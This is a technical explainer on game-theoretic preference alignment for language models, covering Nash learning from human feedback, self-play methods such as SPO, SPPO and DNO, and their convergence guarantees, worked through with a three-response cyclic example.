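# Applying algorithms for two-player zero-sum games to language model alignment

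## What is the game, and what would solving it give?

Preference alignment is the stage of training that teaches an already fluent language model to give the answers people prefer. Someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Most methods convert these picks into a numerical score for each answer and then train the model to score highly. A newer family of methods uses the comparisons directly and treats training as a two-player zero-sum game, in which two copies of the model compete to give the answer people would pick and one copy's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved the central theorem about such games in 1928, and general algorithms for solving them date from the 1950s. Those algorithms have convergence guarantees, but whether the guarantees hold for language models depends a good deal on how the game's payoffs add up.

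### Training on a reward

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, lay out in two stages. In the first, developers fit a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives a score to response $y$ for prompt $x$. Nobody observes scores directly, only picks, so the fit needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one response to another a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

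$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% preference, and a reward difference of 1 gives about a 73% preference for the higher-reward response. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

The second stage trains the policy, which is the probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses that a language model gives for a prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

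$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed reference model, usually the model before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \mu)$ is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x))$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when $\pi$ and $\mu$ agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that $\mu$ rarely produces. The whole term is called the KL penalty, and $\tau$ sets its strength. The best policy has a closed form, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\tau)$, so when $\tau$ is small, nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward.

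A reward function is limited because it gives each answer a single score. If people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ and $y_2$ to $y_3$, any reward that fits these preferences must score $y_1$ above $y_3$. But a majority can still prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$, even when each person's preferences are consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three raters. From best to worst, the first ranks the answers $y_3, y_1, y_2$, the second $y_2, y_3, y_1$, and the third $y_1, y_2, y_3$. Two of the three raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. A reward function would have to satisfy $r(y_1) > r(y_2) > r(y_3) > r(y_1)$, which is impossible.

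Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and people's preferences form a cycle. They prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fits this data badly. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.13 for A, 0 for B and −0.13 for C. The fitted model then predicts that people prefer A to C 57% of the time, but they actually do so only 40% of the time. A policy trained hard on this reward ends up always answering A.

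The ranking also depends on which comparisons were collected. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that whenever Bradley-Terry cannot reproduce the true preferences, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution of responses in the training data. If A and C each make up 45% of the sampled responses in the example and B only 10%, the fitted order flips to C, B, A, even though people's preferences are the same.

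### The preference game

The alternative begins with a preference model, a function $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that gives the probability that people prefer one response to another for the same prompt. Because it takes both responses as input, it can represent cyclic preferences as well as rankings. With unlimited data, its correct values do not depend on how often each pair appeared, but with finite data, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge, its accuracy still varies with coverage. Its only structural requirement is antisymmetry, $P(y \succ y' \mid x) = 1 - P(y' \succ y \mid x)$.

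Averaging over prompts, and over the responses that two policies give, extends the preference model to whole policies. $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the win rate of $\pi$ against $\pi'$. In the preference game each player chooses a policy, and the first player's payoff is its win rate minus one half:

$$u(\pi, \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Subtracting the half makes the two players' payoffs sum to zero. Antisymmetry becomes $u(\pi,\pi') = -u(\pi',\pi)$, and any policy earns exactly zero against itself.

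A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Antisymmetry has two consequences for it, and the argument is short. Let $v$ be the best payoff that the first player can guarantee whatever the opponent does:

$$v = \max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} u(\pi,\pi')$$

Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that $v$ also equals $\min_{\pi'}\max_{\pi} u(\pi,\pi')$, so it makes no difference which player commits first. Swapping the players' roles changes the sign of every payoff but leaves the game the same, so $v = -v$, which gives $v = 0$. Some policy $\pi^*$ therefore satisfies $u(\pi^*,\pi) \geq 0$ for every rival $\pi$, meaning that it wins at least half the time against any of them.

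The second player can use the same policy. Any policy $\pi$ played against $\pi^*$ earns $u(\pi,\pi^*) = -u(\pi^*,\pi) \leq 0$, no better than the zero that $\pi^*$ earns against itself. So $(\pi^*,\pi^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium, and solving the game means finding one policy rather than two. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) use this symmetry in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to train a single model against itself, with no separate adversary to store or keep stable.

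In the running example the payoffs for the row response against the column response are:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| **B** | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **C** | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

The equilibrium policy answers A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.4. Checking it takes three lines of arithmetic:

- A earns $0.4(0) + 0.2(0.2) + 0.4(-0.1) = 0$.
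- B earns $0.4(-0.2) + 0.2(0) + 0.4(0.2) = 0$.
- C earns $0.4(0.1) + 0.2(-0.2) + 0.4(0) = 0$.

Each response earns zero against the mixture, so every policy built from these responses does too, and none can beat it. By contrast, always answering A, the policy that the reward model led to, loses to C 60% of the time. In a three-way cycle like this one, each response's probability in the mixture is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the least because A and C are the most evenly matched pair. A result that Munos and colleagues prove about fitted rewards also implies that a Bradley-Terry model trained on responses drawn from this equilibrium would give A, B and C the same score, because each wins exactly half its comparisons there.

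Winning "at least half the time" protects a policy from being beaten, but doesn't mean it beats other policies. The equilibrium in the example never does better than a tie against any of them. The guarantee is also an average over prompts and sampled responses, as judged by the preference model, so individual answers can lose. In the example, the equilibrium policy answers B a fifth of the time, and A beats B comfortably.

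Munos and colleagues argue that such mixing serves a divided population better. In their example, three types of people exist in nearly equal numbers, and their combined preferences form a cycle over three responses. The policy that maximises reward puts all its probability on one response, and a tiny shift in the proportions of the three types moves all of it to another. The equilibrium policy gives each response a probability near one third and changes only slightly when the proportions shift. The difference is smaller in practice, because ordinary RLHF does not purely maximise reward. Its KL penalty also spreads probability across responses and makes the switch gradual.

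### Where the formulation came from

The idea predates language model alignment and comes from work on dueling bandits, a learning problem in which a system repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. For example, a search engine might compare two rankings of the same results. Researchers had mostly assumed that there is a Condorcet winner, a single option that beats every other one, but the A-B-C example has none. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped the assumption by letting the learner randomise. They defined the von Neumann winner as a probability distribution over options that beats or ties every rival, which is the same as the Nash equilibrium policy above. They prove that one always exists, using essentially the minimax argument, and note that a Condorcet winner, where there is one, is also the unique von Neumann winner. Swamy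 and colleagues trace the concept back further, to social choice theory in the 1960s, where it was called the minimax winner.

A language model needs nothing extra to randomise, because it already produces answers by sampling, and any mixture of responses to a prompt is itself a policy.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first bringing this objective to RLHF. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), they reduced finding a von Neumann winner to finding equilibria in a class of Markov games, which unfold over a sequence of states. Later in 2023, Munos and colleagues named the approach Nash learning from human feedback. They replaced the reward model with a learned preference model, added a KL penalty, and tested the result on a text summarisation task. Most of the language model work since then uses some version of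 their game.

### How far a policy is from equilibrium

Training rarely lands on the exact equilibrium, so the theory needs a measure of how far off a policy is. The duality gap takes the best payoff that any rival can obtain against a policy and subtracts the worst payoff to which a rival can hold that policy:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1} u(\pi_1,\pi) - \min_{\pi_2} u(\pi,\pi_2)$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\pi$ is an equilibrium policy. Because the game is antisymmetric, the rival that does best against $\pi$ also gives $\pi$ its worst payoff, so the gap is twice that rival's payoff. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) states that this relation also holds for the version with a KL penalty. A gap of 0.1 therefore means that no rival wins more than 55% of the time against $\pi$.

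Always answering A has a gap of 0.2, because C earns 0.1 against it. Always answering B or always answering C has a gap of 0.4. Choosing uniformly among the three reduces the gap to about 0.07, and the best reply is then A.

With three responses, one can find the best rival by inspection. For a language model, the maximum is over all policies on all possible texts, which nobody can compute. Testing the model against a few rivals gives only a lower bound on the gap. If one of them wins 60% of the time, the gap is at least 0.2, but even when the model beats all five rivals it is tested against, a sixth could still beat it.

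### Adding the KL penalty

Most practical methods do not solve the preference game itself. They solve the regularised game, which charges each player a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$u_\tau(\pi,\pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\mu)$$

The opponent's penalty has a plus sign because the opponent's loss is the first player's gain. The game stays zero-sum and antisymmetric, so the argument for a shared policy still holds. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The preference model may be accurate only on responses resembling those the reference model produces, and developers may want to stay near a policy they know to be safe. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, describe the penalty's coefficient as reflecting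 how much one trusts the preference model, and say that in practice people tune it by search.

There is a mathematical benefit too. The unregularised game can have many equilibria, whereas Munos and colleagues prove that the regularised game has exactly one. The reason, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, is that the penalty makes the payoff strictly concave in the first player's policy and strictly convex in the second's. Economists know the solution as a quantal response equilibrium. It satisfies an equation that looks like the RLHF closed form, with the win rate against the equilibrium itself standing where the reward stood:

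$$\pi^*_\tau(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi^*_\tau \mid x)/\tau\big)$$

Unlike in the reward case, $\pi^*_\tau$ appears on both sides of the equation, so algorithms have to approach it by repeated updates instead of computing it directly.

However, the regularised game has a different solution. If the reference model in the running example picks A, B and C with equal probability and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium becomes roughly (0.427, 0.267, 0.306) instead of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Always answering A beats this new equilibrium policy 52.3% of the time. A smaller τ brings the policy closer to the original equilibrium, and a larger one moves it towards the reference model.

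So the promise of winning at least half the time needs restating. Rearranging $u_\tau(\pi^*_\tau,\pi) \geq 0$ gives

$$P(\pi^*_\tau \succ \pi) \geq \tfrac{1}{2} + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\mu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$$

Another policy can beat $\pi^*_\tau$ only if it diverges further from the reference model, and then by at most τ times the extra divergence.

When a reward function explains the preferences, so that they contain no cycles, and policies are unconstrained, solving the game is unnecessary because, as Swamy and colleagues point out, the equilibrium coincides with the policy that maximises that reward. Constraints can separate the two. Munos and colleagues construct three responses with Bradley-Terry rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and allow only policies that give the first response twice the probability of the second. The policy (2/3, 1/3, 0) has the highest expected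 reward, about 0.73, against 0.69 for always giving the third response. But always giving the third response is preferred to that policy with probability 50/99. Because the margin is so thin and the constraint so contrived, the example shows little more than that the two can differ in principle, though Munos and colleagues observe that a strong KL penalty can impose a similar constraint softly.

Training produces a sequence of policies, and a guarantee may apply to either the average iterate, which is the mixture of all of them, or the last iterate, which is the final policy. Many classical methods guarantee only that the average iterate converges to the equilibrium. Their individual policies may keep circling it, in the running example from mostly A to mostly C to mostly B and back to mostly A. Using the mixture would mean keeping many copies of a large model and drawing one at random for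 each answer, whereas developers normally keep only the final one. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by this distinction, and methods such as *COMAL* (2024) have proofs that the last iterate converges.

Many of these algorithms' guarantees depend on additive structure. The simplest kind is a separable payoff, which is the sum of one term that depends only on the first player's response and one that depends only on the second's, such as the difference between the two responses' rewards. Another kind is a stepwise-additive value, which is the expected sum of the payoffs that the players receive at each token, reasoning step or conversation turn.

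## How does a model playing against itself become a training method?

The basic self-play algorithm, multiplicative weights, needs neither kind of additive structure. It treats each complete answer as a single move and works for any table of payoffs. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), Freund and Schapire built it from a prediction method by Littlestone and Warmuth. Language model researchers usually start from the version in Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights* (1999).

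### One round of self-play

In each round the current policy $\pi_t$ plays against a copy of itself. The update multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of η times its win rate, where η is the step size, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)}{Z_t(x)}$$

The normalising constant $Z_t(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses.

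Suppose the policy in the running example starts by choosing A, B and C equally often. Against that policy A wins 53.3% of the time, B 50% and C 46.7%. With η = 10, one update moves the probabilities to 45%, 32% and 23%. The next round measures win rates against this new policy. C beats A, so C's win rate rises as A becomes more common.

The same update is also the solution of a small optimisation problem, which is to choose the policy that maximises

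$$P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

This is the RLHF objective with three substitutions. The reward is the win rate against the current policy, the reference model is the current policy, and 1/η replaces τ. Each round of self-play is therefore a small RLHF problem with a new reward and a new reference model. Methods that repeatedly trade expected gain against distance from the current point are called mirror descent. With squared Euclidean distance in place of KL divergence, the same method gives ordinary gradient ascent.

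### Why the average approaches equilibrium

The win rates change every round, so it isn't obvious that chasing them leads anywhere. The proof that it does relies on regret, which compares what the policy won with what the best single response would have won in the same rounds:

$$R_T = \max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y \succ \pi_t) - \frac{T}{2}$$

The policy's own total is exactly $T/2$ because it always plays itself.

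Take one prompt with $N$ possible responses and a policy that starts out uniform. Taking the logarithm of the update and adding up all $T$ rounds gives, for any response $y$,

$$\log \pi_{T+1}(y) = -\log N + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y \succ \pi_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log Z_t$$

A probability is never more than one, so the left side is never more than zero. Therefore

$$\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y \succ \pi_t) \leq \log N + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log Z_t$$

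Now $Z_t$ needs an upper bound. It is the average of $\exp(\eta \times \text{win rate})$ over responses drawn from $\pi_t$. Those win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average exactly one half. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for such averages, then gives $\log Z_t \leq \eta/2 + \eta^2/8$. Substituting this and dividing by η leaves

$$R_T \leq \frac{\log N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

A small η makes the first term large and a large η makes the second term large. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{8 \log N / T}$, which gives

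$$R_T \leq \sqrt{\frac{T \log N}{2}}$$

Regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks to zero.

The last step turns regret into a duality gap. Let $\bar\pi$ be the average policy over the $T$ rounds. A response's win rate against $\bar\pi$ is the average of its win rates against the individual policies, so no response beats $\bar\pi$ by more than $R_T/T$ above one half. No mixture of responses can either. Since the gap is twice the best rival's payoff,

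$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi) \leq \frac{2R_T}{T} \leq \sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{T}}$$

In the classical setup, two players each run such an algorithm. Swamy and colleagues justify training a single model by induction. If both players have the same policy in one round, antisymmetry means they face the same payoffs, so they make the same update and have the same policy in the next round.

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) works with any learning rule whose regret per round goes to zero, not just multiplicative weights. After $T$ rounds, the average policy's gap is at most twice the rule's regret divided by $T$. The gap shrinks faster, roughly as $1/T$, when one policy beats all others by a clear margin and no other pair of policies has a larger margin. But this faster bound is proportional to the number of policies rather than its logarithm, which makes it useless when the options are all possible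 texts.

### How many rounds the guarantee needs

Setting the bound equal to a target gap $\epsilon$ gives $T = 2\log N/\epsilon^2$. A gap of 0.01 means no rival wins more than 50.5% of the time, and the bound then gives $T = 20{,}000 \times \log N$ updates. The running example has three responses, so $\log N$ is about 1.1 and $T$ is about 22,000.

For a language model, $N$ is the number of possible answers. If answers are 100 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ of them. The logarithm of this number is only about 1,082, so the bound is about 22 million updates. That is only about a thousand times more than for three possible answers, but it is still far more than anyone runs, because each update requires sampling answers from the current model, judging them and training again.

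Wu, Sun and colleagues used three iterations in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), as did Tsai, Nanda and colleagues in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), who report that the largest run of the method they studied used six. After three iterations, the upper bound on the gap for 100-token answers is about 27, which guarantees nothing because no gap can exceed 1. Three iterations may still achieve something, since the bound covers the worst possible preferences and a starting policy that generates tokens at random.

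In practice, training starts from a good model, and the bound can take this into account. Averaging the proof's equation for a single response over responses drawn from a rival policy $q$ replaces the term $\log N$ with $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_1)$, which measures how far the starting model is from $q$. This term may be small if $q$ is the equilibrium policy and the starting model is already close to it.

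However, that version of the bound only limits how badly the average policy loses to the equilibrium policy. The duality gap depends on the strongest rival, which may be much further from the starting model. Suppose that rival always gives one particular 100-token answer, and the starting model assigns probability one half to each token in it. The distance is then $100 \log 2$, about 69, and the bound requires 1.4 million updates instead of 22 million. If the starting model would almost never write that answer, most of this reduction disappears. Wu and colleagues' theorem gives a gap that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, but its proof treats this distance as a constant, which they acknowledge is large.

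### From the update to a training loss

The update is easy to do by hand for three responses, but a language model has no table of probabilities to multiply. Its probabilities come from its weights, and changing them to make one response more likely changes the probabilities of many others. It is also impossible to compute $Z_t$, which sums over every possible text. Practical methods therefore differ mainly in how they adjust the weights to bring the model closer to the policy that the update specifies.

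Swamy and colleagues use standard reinforcement learning to update the policy. Their practical version of SPO samples a piece of behaviour from the current policy, compares it with a queue of recent samples (typically ten) and uses its win rate as the reward. An off-the-shelf algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then trains the policy on that reward. They tested this on a small three-option game and on simulated robots rather than on language models. Wu and colleagues argue that PPO is hard to keep stable when fine-tuning large models, and propose fitting the update directly by regression.

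Their method has the same full name as Swamy and colleagues', but they developed it independently and abbreviate it SPPO. It begins with the logarithm of the update:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \log Z_t(x)$$

A language model can compute the left side because it assigns a probability to any given text. If the right side were known, training could minimise the squared difference between the two sides over sampled answers. If that difference were zero for every possible answer, the new model would be exactly the multiplicative weights update.

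Wu and colleagues estimate the win rate on the right from samples. For each prompt, they draw five answers from the current model and compare them with one another using a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. An answer's estimated win rate is its average result against all five, including a tie with itself, so an answer that always beats the other four gets 90%, not 100%. They train only on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

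Estimating $Z_t$ would take further samples and many more comparisons, so SPPO replaces $\log Z_t$ with the fixed number η/2. The loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_t}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2\right]$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimated win rate. The rule is easy to read. Answers that win more than half the time should become likelier, answers that win less than half should become rarer, and an answer that ties should stay where it is.

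The error from replacing $\log Z_t$ with η/2 depends on η. The average win rate of a policy's own answers is one half, so $\log Z_t$ is never below η/2, and the regret proof showed that it exceeds η/2 by at most $\eta^2/8$. For a gap of 0.01, the theory sets η to 0.02, which limits the error to 0.00005. But Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000 in their experiments. They derive the correct constant for two extreme cases. It is η/2 if every comparison is an independent coin flip, and $\log((e^\eta - 1)/\eta)$ if the answers have a strict ranking and the better one always wins. For η = 1,000, the second value is about 993, while η/2 is 500. They chose η/2 partly because intransitive preferences motivated the work, and they suggest tuning the constant as an alternative.

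When the constant is too small, the target probabilities add up to more than one. No policy can match them all, so minimizing the loss produces a compromise that is no longer the multiplicative weights update. Wu and colleagues prove convergence for the loss with the exact $\log Z_t$, not for the one they train with.

The SPPO paper defends its use of an approximate constant by comparing SPPO with policy gradient methods, which raise an answer's probability in proportion to its reward. In those methods, subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the constant needn't be exact. But this is true only when the answers are sampled from the model being trained. SPPO samples its answers once at the start of each iteration, and the model changes as it trains on them, so they no longer come from the current model. SPPO also keeps only the best and worst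 of five answers, so even at the first step the training answers aren't distributed like the model's own.

The regret bound also assumes small steps, but with η = 1,000 the target for an answer that wins 60% of the time is to multiply its probability by $e^{100}$. A model fully trained to this target would put nearly all its probability on the few answers that win most. Each iteration makes a single pass over about 20,000 prompts, so the model presumably moves only part of the way, and how far it moves depends on the optimiser's settings as much as on η.

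### Cancelling the constant instead

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) avoids $Z_t$ in a different way. The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it vanishes when one subtracts the equation for one answer from the equation for another:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}\right] = P(y_1 \succ \pi_t \mid x) - P(y_2 \succ \pi_t \mid x)$$

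*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the logistic function σ to both sides and trains the model to make them match, using a cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for predicting probabilities. The two answers don't have to come from the current model, so the training data can include answers from a stronger one.

Wu and colleagues object that a loss on pairs controls only the relative probability of two answers, so training can make the worse answer much less likely without making the better one more likely. This couldn't happen with exact win rates for every pair, because the relative probabilities would then determine the whole policy, given that probabilities sum to one. But the objection is reasonable when there are only one or two pairs per prompt, and SPPO addresses it by setting a separate target for each answer.

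Rosset and colleagues ran a simpler version of DNO than the one they analysed. It samples several answers from the current model, adds one from GPT-4, has GPT-4 judge them all, and keeps pairs with a clear winner. It then trains with the loss from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DNO loss becomes the DPO loss if every target probability is 1.

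The exact targets can't exceed about 0.73, which is σ(1), because two win rates differ by at most 1. In the running example, the win rates of A and C against the uniform policy differ by 0.067, so the target is 0.52. Rosset and colleagues point out that multiplying the win rates and 1/η by the same number pushes the targets towards 1 without changing the exact update. This number needn't be too large if only clear-cut pairs are kept. Tsai and colleagues, who reimplemented the method independently, note that a large difference on a judge's 0-to-6 rating scale isn't a calibrated difference in win rates. They conclude that the practical procedure doesn't inherit the theoretical guarantees.

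DNO does have one guarantee for individual policies. Because each exact update maximises the win rate against $\pi_t$ minus a KL charge, and staying put would score one half,

$$P(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \geq \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

Each new policy beats the one before it. Rosset and colleagues present this as steady improvement, which is fair when preferences have no cycles. With cyclic preferences, training can return to the starting policy even though each policy beat its predecessor.

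### The last policy spirals away

The regret bound applies to the average policy, so Cai and colleagues list SPO, SPPO and DNO among the methods with average-iterate guarantees. But the practical versions of SPO and DNO return the single policy that does best on validation data. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but the regret bound does not apply to that policy.

In the running example the individual policies do not converge. Starting from the uniform policy with η = 10, a step size large enough to make the pattern visible quickly, exact multiplicative weights produces the following:

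| Updates | A | B | C | KL from equilibrium | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 1.34 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 2.41 | 0.20 |

The policy goes once around the cycle and returns to A, with more weight on A than the first time, even though every update beats the policy before it. The average of the first 15 policies has a gap of about 0.05, while the next policy has a gap of 0.20.

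The fifth column is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t)$, where $\pi^*$ is the equilibrium policy (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). It is a useful measure because a policy close to equilibrium in this sense also has a small duality gap, by an inequality that *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow* (2026) uses. Putting the update into the definition shows how the distance changes in one round:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) = \log Z_t - \eta\,P(\pi^* \succ \pi_t)$$

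Every response in the example ties with the equilibrium mixture, so $P(\pi^* \succ \pi_t)$ is 1/2 for every $\pi_t$. The term $\log Z_t$ is greater than η/2 unless all three responses have the same win rate against $\pi_t$, which happens only at the equilibrium. The right side is therefore positive everywhere else, so each update moves the policy further from equilibrium.

A smaller step size slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it, because the distance from equilibrium still grows each round by an amount roughly proportional to $\eta^2$. With η = 0.02, one trip around the cycle takes roughly 3,500 updates. After the 22,000 updates that guarantee the average policy a gap of 0.01, the distance has grown from 0.044 to about 0.047, so the last policy is slightly further from equilibrium than the starting model. If training runs long enough at a fixed step size, the policy approaches the boundary,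 where at least one response has almost no probability. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) uses the same KL distance to show that this tendency persists when the players update from randomly sampled moves.

Swamy and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they trained a simulated four-legged robot on cyclic preferences over where it finished. Each finishing position lost to positions in the next sector around a circle, and within a sector the outer edge was better than the centre. By symmetry, the equilibrium spreads finishing positions evenly around the circle. During training, the robot's finishing position moved around in full circles, matching the equilibrium only on average.

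The spiral occurs only if the equilibrium is mixed. If one response beats every other, $P(\pi^* \succ \pi_t)$ stays above one half until the policy settles on that response. With small enough steps, the right side of the last equation is then negative, and the final policy converges without averaging.

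## What changes when the payoff splits into one term per player?

A separable payoff removes the spiral. In the preference game, such a payoff has to be a difference of rewards:

$$u(y,y') = r(y) - r(y')$$

*Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) allows the payoff to be any sum $f(y) + g(y')$ in games whose players have different roles, but antisymmetry restricts the sum. A response earns zero against itself, so $f(y) + g(y) = 0$ for every $y$, and $g$ must equal $-f$. The rewards can differ between prompts, but each prompt is a separate game, so the formulas below omit the prompt.

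### The opponent cancels

With a separable payoff, one round of multiplicative weights gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, r(y)\big)\,\exp\!\big(-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}[r(y')]\big)$$

The last factor is the same for every response, so normalizing the probabilities cancels it, and the update no longer depends on the opponent. Starting from the reference model μ, the policy after $t$ rounds is proportional to $\mu(y)\exp(\eta t\, r(y))$, which is the RLHF closed form with $\tau = 1/(\eta t)$. Another round of self-play therefore has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF. For example, ten rounds with η = 1 give the same policy as RLHF with τ = 0.1.

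Each round also multiplies the probability of an inferior response, relative to the best one, by $e^{-\eta g}$, where $g$ is the difference in their rewards. The last iterate therefore converges to the highest-reward response for any step size.

With a KL penalty, each round maximises the expected reward minus $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$ and minus $\frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)$. Write $\ell_t(y)$ for $\log(\pi_t(y)/\mu(y))$, ignoring terms that are the same for every response. The update is then

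$$\ell_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\ell_t(y) + \eta\, r(y)}{1 + \eta\tau}$$

Its only resting point is $\ell(y) = r(y)/\tau$, and the distance from that point shrinks by a factor of $1+\eta\tau$ every round. The equilibrium of the regularised game is therefore

$$\pi^*_\tau(y) \propto \mu(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\tau\big)$$

which is the policy that RLHF aims for. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) derives this closed form for tabular policies, meaning policies with a separate adjustable number for every response.

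The convergence guarantees all still hold, but the game becomes nearly trivial. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that when payoffs are differences of ratings, the choice of opponent doesn't affect the solution, so training against one fixed opponent is enough.

### Bradley-Terry win rates are not separable

A preference game that follows the Bradley-Terry model need not be separable. Its payoffs are win rates, which are a logistic function of the difference in rewards, not the difference itself. Take three responses with rewards 4, 2 and 0. The best beats the middle one 88.1% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst 88.1% of the time. If the payoffs were separable, these two margins of 38.1 points over one half would add up to a margin of 76.2 points between the best and the worst. But a margin over one half can't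 exceed 50 points, and the actual margin is 48.2.

Without a KL penalty, the split doesn't change the solution. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game monotonic when its payoff is an increasing function of the difference between the players' ratings, and they prove that the equilibrium of such a game puts all its weight on the top-rated players.

The choice of opponent does affect training when the payoff is a win probability, because the opponent's reward no longer cancels. Against an opponent with reward 0, a response with reward 6 wins 99.75% of the time and one with reward 8 wins 99.97%. Training against that opponent barely distinguishes the two responses, although the second beats the first 88% of the time head to head. Balduzzi and colleagues argue for self-play on these grounds even when there are no cycles, because a copy of the current model is never so weak that every response beats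 it.

With a KL penalty, the equilibrium itself changes. Putting Bradley-Terry win rates into the fixed-point equation for the regularised game gives

$$\pi^*_\tau(y) \propto \mu(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*_\tau}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big]\right)$$

The equilibrium policy still appears on both sides of the equation because the opponent's policy now adds more than a constant. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* describes the exponent as linear in the opponent's policy.

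Part of the discrepancy is just a matter of units. Near zero the logistic function has a slope of 1/4, so for small reward differences the preference game with penalty τ behaves like RLHF with penalty 4τ. For larger differences no choice of τ makes the two agree. With rewards of 4, 2 and 0 and a uniform reference model, setting the two penalties so that the best response gets about the same probability gives:

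| | Reward 4 | Reward 2 | Reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RLHF, τ = 0.57** | 97.0% | 2.9% | 0.09% |
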